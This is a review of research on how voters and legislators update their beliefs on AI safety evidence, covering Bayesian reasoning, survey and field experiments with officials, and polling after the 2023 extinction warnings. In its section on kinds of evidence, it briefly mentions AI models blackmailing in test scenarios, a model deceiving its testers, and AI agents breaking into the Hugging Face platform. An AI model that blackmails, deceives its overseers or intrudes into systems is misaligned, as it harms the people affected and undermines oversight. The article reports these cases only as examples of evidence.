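# How the Public and Legislators Respond to Technical Evidence About AI Safety

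## Warnings, test results and incidents: how a change of mind is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Much of its evidence is technical and comes from the companies that build the systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or from government institutes and independent testers. Voters and legislators, most of whom have no technical training, have to interpret this evidence. Political scientists, psychologists and pollsters study what people come to believe in response, which rules they want, and whether legislation follows. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this young field "pre-paradigmatic", partly because researchers measure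 even the same attitude in inconsistent ways.

### Four kinds of input

Reasons to worry about AI reach the public in four forms.

- A speculative warning is a claim that AI may cause serious harm in future, resting on argument or authority and not on an observed case. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as Kestin and Soares (2026) recount in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.
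- A demonstration is a test built to show that a harmful behaviour can occur, not how often it occurs in use. Anthropic's blackmail tests of 2025, which placed models in an invented company, are the best-known case.
- A safety test result is a measurement of what an AI system did under set conditions, which a developer or an outside evaluator then publishes. A typical one is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refused. Developers print such figures in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.
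- An incident is an event in which an AI system affected real people or systems outside a test, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Demonstrations and safety test results are easy to confuse because both come from a laboratory and are reported as numbers. If researchers tune a scenario until a model misbehaves, and the model then misbehaves in 80 of 100 runs, the 80% applies to that scenario and doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

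Disputes over which of these inputs ought to move people often confuse when the harm occurs with whether the claim rests on observation or argument. A forecast that chatbots will replace call-centre workers next year concerns a near-term harm but rests on argument. A record of a model deceiving its testers is an observation, even if the harm people fear from it is decades off. If a poll finds that people care more about wrongful arrests that have already happened than about human extinction, the pollster cannot tell from that result whether they are responding to nearness or to the better evidence.

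To tell whether people respond to better evidence or to an issue feeling closer to them, a researcher has to hold one fixed and vary the other. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of American attitudes to science funding, tries to make the issue feel closer. Participants used an AI tool to co-write a personal account in which they waited 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to research training grants. If the cuts then feel closer to them, that shows a change in perceived distance, but not whether better evidence would have changed anyone's mind.

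### When evidence should move a belief, and when it should not

Updating means changing a belief, or the confidence in it, because of new information. Probability theory has an exact rule for how far a belief should move, known as Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Call the odds before the evidence the prior odds and the odds after it the posterior odds. Then:

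posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives this rule by writing Bayes' theorem once for the claim and once for its negation, then dividing the first by the second. The overall probability of the evidence cancels, so nobody has to estimate it.

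Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI system will deceive its operators. A test then yields a result that she would expect 60% of the time if this were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Because the result is three times as likely if the claim is true, her odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

The same evidence moves people by different amounts depending on how likely they already thought the claim was. Evidence that triples the odds takes one person from 1% to about 3%, and another from 50% to 75%. Two groups in a survey may therefore shift by very different numbers of percentage points even though they interpret the evidence in the same way. Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable, so a legislator who remains doubtful after hearing an alarming test result has not necessarily ignored it. In an example from Orloff and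 Bloom, a disease affects 0.5% of people, and a screening test catches 99% of cases but wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by about 50, but the patient still has only a 20% chance of being ill.

The ratios for separate pieces of evidence can be multiplied if the pieces are independent, both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false. Under that condition, a second result with a ratio of 3 would raise the 25% to 50%. News coverage often breaks this condition. Ten articles about one test are one piece of evidence, and a reader who counts them as ten will end up far too sure.

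Now suppose that a company announces that its new model is dangerous. One listener thinks there is a 95% chance that the company would say this if it were true, and a 90% chance that it would say it if it were false, since alarm advertises the product's power or invites rules that burden smaller rivals. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so his estimate that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 10.5%. If he thought the warning equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and his estimate should stay at 10%. That is correct reasoning given his view of the company, and it doesn't mean he has concluded that the model is safe, only that the warning gave him no evidence either way. If his view of the company is mistaken, changing his mind requires arguing about that view, because repeating the warning will have no effect.

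Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that a newspaper's endorsement of a presidential candidate moved readers less when the paper's politics made it predictable. According to the Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements shifted less than 1% of voter preference, while surprising ones shifted up to 3%. Brown University (2011) listed The New York Times' endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News' endorsement of George W. Bush among the least credible in 2000. The data come from surveys of voting intentions and newspaper readership, and readers choose their papers, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

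### What each research design can show

Bayes' rule specifies how people should update their beliefs when they see new evidence. Finding out whether they did, and why, is harder, and study designs differ considerably in what they can establish.

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different material and then asks them all the same questions. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them larger than sampling error comes from the material. Identifying which part of the material caused the difference takes more care. In *The As-If Machine*, 333 people co-wrote the personal account, 331 read a story about a girl whom immunotherapy had cured of cancer, and 343 used the same AI writing tool on a topic unrelated to policy, such as meeting a celebrity. Comparing the personal-account group with the group that wrote on unrelated topics removes the effect of simply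 writing with an AI tool. Comparing it with the group that read the cancer story guards against people giving the answer they think the researchers want. Control groups can't show whether the effect lasts or whether anyone would come across such material in ordinary life.

*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Butler and colleagues, 2017) applied the same design to officials. It put short descriptions of other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies into national surveys of US municipal officials and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology disposed them against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn more about it. This failure happens before any updating, so Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise a belief after seeing evidence, does not cover it.

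A before-and-after survey without a control group asks the same people twice, with an event in between. Kestin and Soares did this in March 2026 at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk. About 180 people came and 89 answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI development, left largely unimpeded, ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to draw conclusions from. The groups had started from similar estimates,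 so their starting points do not explain why newcomers and experts responded differently.

The answers rose after the talk, but the cause is less certain. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt social pressure to report higher risks afterward. They report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the upward shift, which is strong evidence that answers rose. But the ratio only compares the observed share of upward moves with an even split between up and down, so it isn't evidence about the cause. People who raised their estimates also tended to grow more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real updating, though a wish to agree with the speaker might produce the same pattern. A randomly chosen group that answered before and after a talk on another subject would have helped identify the cause.

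Repeated polls can track opinion across a whole population, which a lecture audience doesn't represent. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, as Dreksler and colleagues calculate, and the margin on the difference between two such polls is about 4.4 points. Many of the small changes that make headlines are within that margin. The polls must also use the same wording and sample the same population. When asked about the Center for AI Safety's sentence, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93% of the lecture audience in 2026, before the talk. These figures don't show a trend because they describe three different groups. Germany had a suitable tracker, which surveyed a thousand people each month between 2020 and 2024. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no such tracker in the United States. Even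 a good tracker shows only that opinion changed after an event, not that the event caused the change, because other news that month could also have caused it.

In a focus group, a moderator talks at length with a handful of people to learn which words they use, what they misunderstand and what reasons they give, including reasons that no questionnaire writer had thought of. The group is too small to show what share of the country agrees with its members.

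A field experiment is a randomised trial on people going about their normal work. A researcher might email a summary of test results to a randomly chosen half of a legislature's offices and something unrelated to the rest, then count the replies and meetings that follow. Randomisation matters because legislators who resemble each other behave alike anyway. *How do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* (Pereira, 2022) notes that governments of the same party seem to learn from one another, but also tend to share problems, preferences and constituents' demands, and observation alone cannot separate these explanations. Field experiments measure real behaviour, but their weakness is that legislators can open an email or accept a meeting without changing their beliefs, let alone their vote.

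### Belief, policy support and salience

A study can find a large effect on one attitude and none on a related one. Belief is what people hold to be true, for example that advanced AI is likely to cause a disaster. Policy support is what they want done. Salience is how important they think the issue is compared with other issues. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures belief and policy support separately, asking on two seven-point scales whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to society and whether it requires regulation. A person can think extinction is absurd but still want strict rules because of fraud, or fear a catastrophe but trust no government to regulate AI.

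Surveys most often miss salience. Respondents can agree that AI risk should be "a global priority" without giving up any other priority. Asking people to rank AI against health care or prices measures salience better. Dreksler and colleagues warn that knowing how concerned people are about AI does not reveal how they intend to vote. For a legislator, that gap may matter more than the concern. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention in general and on the economic side of AI, but not on its ethical implications.

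### Signs of a changed mind in a legislature

Legislators rarely fill in a survey before and after a hearing, so researchers mostly infer their beliefs from what they do. Four signs are open to view, and each has an innocent explanation:

- New sponsors. A member with no record on AI, or a hostile one, who puts her name to a safety bill has probably moved. But sponsorship is cheap, and it may be a favour to a colleague.
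- Altered bill text. If a bill gains a duty to report exactly the failure that a test brought to light, the test is a likely source. Amendments also come out of bargaining with industry and between parties.
- Votes. A vote against one's own earlier position, or against one's party, is informative. A vote with the party hardly is.
- Evidence cited in findings, the opening clauses in which a bill sets out the facts behind it. Staff can add citations after the sponsor has made up his mind.

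The odds rule applies to these inferences too. A sign is good evidence that a member changed her mind only if it is much more probable when she did than when she did not. A bill that appears days after an event often fails this test. John Kingdon argued in his influential 1984 study of US federal policymaking that attention to a problem passes too quickly for anyone to draft a solution from scratch. In his account, which Cairney (2018) retells in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" and attach those solutions to whatever problem comes along. A sponsor who had a draft ready in May and introduces it after an incident in July held the same belief throughout, and the incident changed only the bill's chance of a hearing. Useful checks are whether an earlier version of the text exists, what the sponsor said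 before the event, and whether anything in the bill depends on what the event revealed.

Inaction is also hard to interpret, because a legislature can pass nothing even when the evidence has persuaded many of its members. Signé's review cites Birkland's 1998 finding that crises and accidents do not automatically create an opening for policy. Much depends on whether the cause and the harm are clear and whether organised groups are ready to push the issue. Later research in the same review distinguishes getting a policy onto the agenda from getting it adopted, where vetoes and party numbers matter.

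## Legislators and expert evidence up to 2023

Researchers can only guess at legislators' beliefs from bills and votes, but they can also give officials a piece of evidence and ask them about it. Most such experiments concern drugs, food, housing and public spending. Early research on AI and legislators mostly measured other things, such as who clicked on a link and which party backed which rule. Judging how officials treat an expert finding after reading it therefore still requires starting with studies of other topics.

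### When experts contradict the party

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 US policymakers, from township officials to state legislators and their staff, about three disputed policies. Needle exchanges give drug users clean needles to slow the spread of diseases such as HIV. Bans on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) target crops with altered DNA. Rent control limits what landlords may charge for some homes. The evidence on each policy was a one-sentence statement that experts at several universities had examined the issue and concluded that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that GMO foods are safe to eat, or that rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing.

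Republicans who had not seen this sentence supported both needle exchanges and rent control much less than Democrats did. The needle-exchange finding therefore conflicted with Republicans' views, and the rent-control finding with Democrats' views. The GMO finding fit Republicans' views slightly better than Democrats'.

For each policy, Lee asked respondents what percentage of the relevant experts accept the finding and whether they themselves support the policy. He measured the effect of the sentence in two ways. In the cross-subject design, an ordinary survey experiment, only a randomly chosen group read the sentence before answering. In the within-subject design, the people who had answered without the sentence then read it and answered again. The within-subject design shows which people changed their answers, but respondents may guess what the researcher hopes for, or stick to their first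 answer to look consistent.

The table gives the average movement towards the experts' position in Lee's data, as a percentage of the full length of the answer scale.

| | Needle exchanges | GMO bans | Rent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about experts, cross-subject | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Belief about experts, within-subject | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| Policy preference, cross-subject | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Policy preference, within-subject | 3 | 6 | 5 |

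All of these shifts are statistically distinguishable from zero except the cross-subject effect on support for needle exchanges. A shift of 4% to 9% is between a quarter and a half of one step on a seven-point scale.

Beliefs moved more than preferences in nearly every comparison, partly because of what the belief question measured. Someone who has just read that experts at several universities reached a conclusion will raise their estimate of how many experts hold it, so the question also tests whether the respondent was paying attention. Preferences depend on more than the evidence, so an official can accept that needle exchanges do not increase drug use and still oppose them on moral grounds or because voters do.

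Lee concludes that officials moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. The effects on preferences differed between Democrats and Republicans by 1% to 5% of the scale, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. Officials who initially opposed the experts' position also moved towards it after reading the sentence, by 5% on needle exchanges, 12% on GMO bans and 8% on rent control. They moved about as far as undecided respondents, or further.

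Lee's appendix gives several reasons not to read this as proof that party makes no difference. The estimates of the party gap have standard errors of 4% to 6% of the scale, about as large as the effects, so the study could have missed a substantial gap. In addition, 45% of Democrats in the control group already gave needle exchanges the strongest possible support, so their support could not rise, which would hide a party difference if there was one.

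On rent control, the sentence had a clearly larger effect on Republicans than on Democrats when responses are counted only by whether they sided with the experts, not by how strongly. It raised the share of Republicans on the experts' side by 21 percentage points and the share of Democrats by 5. Among those who had not yet agreed with the experts, it won over about 41% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats. Lee accepts that party loyalty seems to influence responses here, alongside a wish to be accurate. The results suggest that unwelcome evidence still moves officials toward the experts' view, but sometimes much less than welcome evidence does.

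### Strong evidence, weak evidence and who chooses it

Lee's respondents all read the same kind of sentence, so his survey can't show whether officials notice how good the evidence is. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues tested this in a later experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors, council members and school board members, which they describe in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. They chose two policies that conservatives tend to favour (stand-your-ground laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence) and two that liberals tend to favour (cash assistance and rent control). Each official read about two of the four policies and saw either strong or weak evidence. Strong evidence came from multiple studies with large samples, while weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote, such as a local news story about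 a single cash programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence hardly changed it. One point is roughly 17% of the scale, about twice the largest effect on preferences in Lee's survey. This is only a rough comparison because the two studies differ in their officials, policies and message lengths. The difference between strong and weak evidence within the experiment is more informative, because respondents who merely wanted to please the researchers could have raised their support in response to the anecdote too.

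The effect of ideology on how officials rated the evidence varied with the policy and the strength of the evidence. Conservatives found strong evidence for cash assistance less persuasive than other officials did. Surprisingly, they were more likely than others to find the weak evidence on rent control convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. Ideology made little difference for the two policies that conservatives favour.

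Both experiments included rent control, and the officials moved in opposite directions. Lee's sentence turned respondents against it, while the strong evidence in the later study raised support by more than a point. Both summaries may be accurate, since a policy can help the tenants it covers and still fail to increase the supply of affordable homes. But an official who responds to good evidence is also responding to someone's choice of which evidence to present. At a legislative hearing, officials usually get both sets of findings at once, but neither experiment presented them together.

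*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) compares legislators with a large sample of the public on how well they estimate the fiscal impact of policy proposals, which can be checked. Legislators' estimates were inaccurate and biased. Expert research made their estimates more accurate and brought their policy positions closer into line with those estimates. Legislators largely resembled the public in how much they knew, how much they learned and how far they used that information.

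Legislators appear to rely on accurate beliefs by the time they vote on a bill. The study attributes this to legislative institutions and procedures rather than to any special skill among members. If that is right, having a process for getting technical findings to members before they vote matters a great deal. An official who reads an AI developer's system card on their own has no obvious advantage over any other lay reader.

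### The first field experiment on AI

In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff tested what would make legislators pay attention to AI. For their paper *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email invited legislators to a webinar that December.

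The emails came in six versions, each combining one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. The content was a narrative, expert information or, for the control group, background on the organisation with a link to its website. The frame stressed either technological and economic competition or the ethical and social implications of AI. Schiff and Schiff explain in an account for the London School of Economics that one narrative was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert versions gave more neutral, factual information and included a fact sheet.

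The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and narratives raised it by 34%.

Both figures are relative to the control group, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If 5% did, expert information raised the rate to 6.4% and narratives raised it to 6.7%, or 14 and 17 extra offices per thousand emails. If only 1% did, each added about three offices per thousand. A 30% increase in response to a cold email may therefore mean only a few dozen more offices across the whole country.

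The gap between 28% and 34% is too small to mean much at any realistic base rate. If the three kinds of content went to equal numbers of offices, about 2,430 each, then at a control rate of 5% the difference between narratives and expert information would be 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The control rate would have to reach roughly 46% before the gap between 28% and 34% passed the usual test of statistical significance, and few unsolicited emails get close to that rate. Schiff and Schiff describe the two as equally effective, and their account for the London School of Economics puts the effect of narratives at 30%. But at a 5% control rate, the experiment would also have missed a real advantage of one percentage point for either kind of content.

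Legislators in both parties engaged as much when AI was framed as an ethical issue as when it was framed as an economic one. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged much more than others, as did offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Some states have many full-time legislative staff, while others have legislatures that sit for about a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this resource gap, since the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most.

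All of these outcomes measure attention. Recipients click on a fact sheet before reading it, so a click cannot show what they made of the contents, and it may come from an assistant rather than the legislator. Schiff and Schiff write in their summary that narratives were "at least as persuasive as expert information", but nobody asked the recipients what they believed about AI before or after the experiment. The experiment tests willingness to learn more, which Volden and colleagues studied with municipal officials, but it does not test what happens after that.

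The experiment compared ways of presenting information about AI, not warnings with evidence, so its result is only weak evidence about whether legislators prefer observations to arguments. The arrest of Robert Williams is good evidence that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but it appeared in the narrative condition because the email told it as a story. A fact sheet can also consist mostly of forecasts.

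### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected local officials before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They asked 524 officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023 the same questions about whether the government should regulate AI, what effects they expected from it between 2025 and 2050, and which federal policies would help.

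Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%, an increase of 18 points, well above the margin of error of about 6 points for a difference between samples of this size. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant in the researchers' model, so the narrowing is less certain than the overall increase.

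Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in what officials expected AI to do, or in their support for any specific policy, even though officials became much keener on regulation. The full results suggest that officials may also have become more pessimistic. On six of 17 questions about the effects of AI, covering jobs, incomes, quality of life, the US economy, democracy and misinformation, answers became more pessimistic by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. These changes lost their significance only after a statistical correction for running many tests at once. The correction is proper, because some of any large batch of tests will look significant by luck, but six shifts in the same direction are hard to dismiss altogether.

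A broader question gave a similar result. In 2022, 37% of officials expected the overall impact of AI up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, the figures were 22% and 55%. This question also measured the outcome of a separate experiment within the survey, so material that respondents had just read may have influenced their answers.

The lack of change on specific policies also has a statistical explanation. To keep the survey short, the researchers showed each official only five of the fifteen policies. That left roughly 170 answers per policy in each year, so only a large shift would have been noticeable. Still, support for regulation in general rose without an obvious rise in support for any one rule, which matters because legislatures have to vote on particular rules.

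It is unclear what caused the rise. The two surveys reached different people, so they cannot show which individuals changed their minds. ChatGPT showed millions of people what AI could do, but GPT-4 and several rival systems also came out between the surveys, press coverage surged, and the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction at about the time of the second survey. Hatz and colleagues say that they cannot rule out other influences. Anything officials learned about risk from ChatGPT came from using the product or reading about it, not from a safety test result.

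Across both years, 52% of officials said they were not adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they were.

### How party politics entered

Around the time of the email experiment, the same researchers surveyed state legislators. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports responses from 129 legislators in 44 states, about 2% of those invited. About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Among Democrats, 76% agreed that social and ethical risks were a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans. The survey is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a party gap of up to 17 points might easily not be statistically significant.

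Some gaps between the parties were still large enough to detect, mostly on what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 points less likely to support building up the government's expertise in AI. The parties also disagreed about uses of AI that involved existing disputes. For example, 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

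Jacobson and colleagues then traced four episodes of state legislation between 2019 and 2022 to see when a shared concern turned into a party fight. In Idaho, the original bill would have required proof that software used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was free of bias. One opponent, speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys, raised the usual objection to speculative warnings, calling bias in the algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" and the unfairness of cash bail a real one.

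A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union then told the committee about a 2017 lawsuit over Medicaid decisions that Idaho had based on an algorithm, and legislators who had been hostile to the bill took an interest. The sponsor, a Republican, also dropped the requirement on bias and kept the one on transparency. The legislature passed the revised bill unanimously. The lawsuit may not fully explain the vote, because the weaker bill was also easier to support. The bail industry, whose business the software threatened, had helped to write the bill.

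In 2019 both parties in Illinois supported a law that required employers to notify candidates and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the applicants they accepted and rejected, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. The technology had barely changed, but the amendment touched on racial equality, where the parties had settled positions, and put a new burden on businesses.

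In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurance companies' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, and no academics appeared. The next year, a bill to restrict facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics, all supporters of the bill, gave evidence on the technology's accuracy and bias. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academic witnesses can help hold a cross-party coalition together. In their survey, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second among seven groups to listen to on AI ethics. But the facial recognition bill also faced far weaker industry opposition and dealt with schools and the police instead of private insurers, and four cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

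A larger body of votes shows a similar divide. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*, Chinnu Parinandi describes how he and his colleagues matched 181 state bills on AI to individual legislators' votes, with data ending in 2022. Jacobson and colleagues cite this research as evidence of party divisions over consumer protection. So the parties were already dividing before ChatGPT, more over remedies than over whether AI carries risks.

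### What to expect from technical safety evidence

None of these researchers showed a legislator the results of an AI safety test. If such results work like the expert findings in the experiments, officials who read a credible one should move towards it by between a quarter of a point and one point on a seven-point scale. Some of those inclined against it should move too. Officials should change their view of the facts more readily than their view of a bill. The Idaho and Illinois cases suggest that party starts to matter when legislators choose a remedy, so a legislator might well accept that a model deceived its testers and still oppose licensing its developer.

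Safety test results will probably influence officials less than this, because they often come from one laboratory that tested one model under one set of conditions. Such results are closer to the weak evidence in the experiment with 232 officials, which had little effect on them. Officials who discount a single alarming result may be applying a sensible standard. Replication by several independent evaluators would bring the evidence closer to the experiment's strong condition, if it arrives before developers replace the model.

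The evidence also comes from a different kind of source. Lee's sentence cited experts at several universities, who had no commercial stake in needle exchanges. Many AI safety results come from the company that makes the product, and an official who thinks the company gains from sounding alarmed has reason to discount them. Briefings by independent research groups might avoid this problem if officials trust the groups. Lee's experts also agreed with each other, whereas AI researchers disagree about the larger risks. In the biggest survey of AI researchers that Hatz and colleagues cite, respondents gave appreciable probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A legislator who hears one expert on catastrophic risk can usually find another who disagrees, and the experiments did not test how legislators respond to conflicting experts.

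AI safety findings are also harder to understand than a claim like "GMO foods are safe to eat." A finding that a model misbehaved in some percentage of runs means little until the reader knows how the testers set up the scenario and what they left out. If legislators learn about as well as the public does, their understanding will depend a lot on who writes the summary.

The largest gap is between what legislators say on a survey and what they do in office. Lee's respondents gave their opinions within minutes of reading the evidence, without lobbyists present or a vote to explain to constituents. The email experiment measured real conduct, but nothing after the click. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* describes a design that connects the two. Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature in person on bills then before them. He briefed each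 member on four bills drawn at random from a set of 16, so he could compare the member's positions on those four with the same member's positions on the rest. AI bills from 2024 onward would suit a similar trial, with briefings on safety test results.

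## Warnings of catastrophe and public opinion since 2023

Most of the warnings the public heard in 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe contained no test results. They came in open letters and interviews, and how persuasive they were depended on who was speaking. Pollsters were already asking Americans about AI that spring, so there is some record of opinion before and after the warnings. Researchers have since studied how thousands of people respond to similar ones.

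### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking developers to pause work on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The magazine Reason reported that Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports more than 33,700 signatures.

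The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction at the end of May. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The statement is a purer case of a speculative warning that relies on authority, because its single sentence gives no reasons for the signatories' concern.

Like newspaper endorsements, the signatures were stronger evidence for readers who found them surprising, such as those who had thought only film-makers and cranks worried about extinction. The signatories endorsed one text and did not each report a finding, so their signatures were not hundreds of separate pieces of evidence.

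The statement also gives no probability. Kestin and Soares compare their Harvard audience with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer to one question about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% can sign the statement in good faith, so a reader would be wrong to take it to mean that most experts expect extinction.

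### Concern before and after the statement

Many Americans were worried before the statement appeared. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults from 16 May, which Reason cites, 61% thought AI could threaten the future of civilisation. On 2 and 3 June, days after the statement came out, Jamie Elsey and David Moss showed it to 2,407 US adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023), they estimate that 59% of the population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The two questions differ, so the figures don't show a trend, but they suggest that most of the agreement existed before the statement.

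One of the June questions can be compared with a mid-April poll, in which Rethink Priorities asked how much people worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. In April, 71% worried only a little or not at all, compared with 68% in June. If one person were drawn at random from each poll, there would be a 52% chance that the June respondent was more worried, where 50% would mean no change. The April poll came after the pause letter, so this comparison doesn't measure the letter's effect.

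The June poll also shows that public estimates of the chance of extinction are not firm. The most common answer was about 1% and the median was 15%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 26%. In April, when Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers, 66% chose "not at all likely". Worry barely changed between the two polls, so the answer format probably explains most of the gap. Reporting the mean instead of the most common answer would give readers a very different idea of public opinion.

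Over a longer period, the polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. It asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 more that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* gives the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two figures for 2025.

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
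| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

A lasting rise from the Center for AI Safety's statement should have made the November 2023 figure higher than the April one, but it is 3 points lower. The margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 points for simple random samples of these sizes, and the weighting that online panels need makes it wider. The small fall may therefore be noise, but any real rise was probably small. The ten-point fall by late 2024 is too large to be sampling error alone. The 2025 rebound is less certain, because YouGov gives a margin of about 4 points for the June poll, and the margin on a difference between two such polls is nearly 6.

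The pause letter may have raised public concern temporarily. YouGov's first poll came twelve days after the letter, so the April figure may already include that rise. A second YouGov poll that month also found nearly half of Americans concerned. If the letter did cause a rise, it had disappeared by the end of 2024.

General unease about AI followed a different course. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. But Pew had already measured 52% in August 2023, so the whole increase had happened by then, over a period that included both letters and the release of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities found slower growth on its question about daily worry. The share who worry at least a fair amount rose from about 30% in spring 2023 to 44% in early 2025, with very little change in roughly the last six months of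 that period.

Some more immediate concerns have kept growing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% in the same survey expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. But people still describe their feelings about AI in much the same words. In 2024, 54% told YouGov (2024) that they felt cautious and 49% that they felt concerned; in spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found 54% and 47%.

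The warnings seem to explain little of this. Worry about AI in general was higher in late 2024 than in spring 2023, while concern about extinction was lower. Both rose in the first half of 2025, when the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society went from 40% in March to 47% in June. Concern about extinction may therefore partly follow general worry about AI.

### Headlines about catastrophe

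Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, instead controlled what people read. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from an online panel, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

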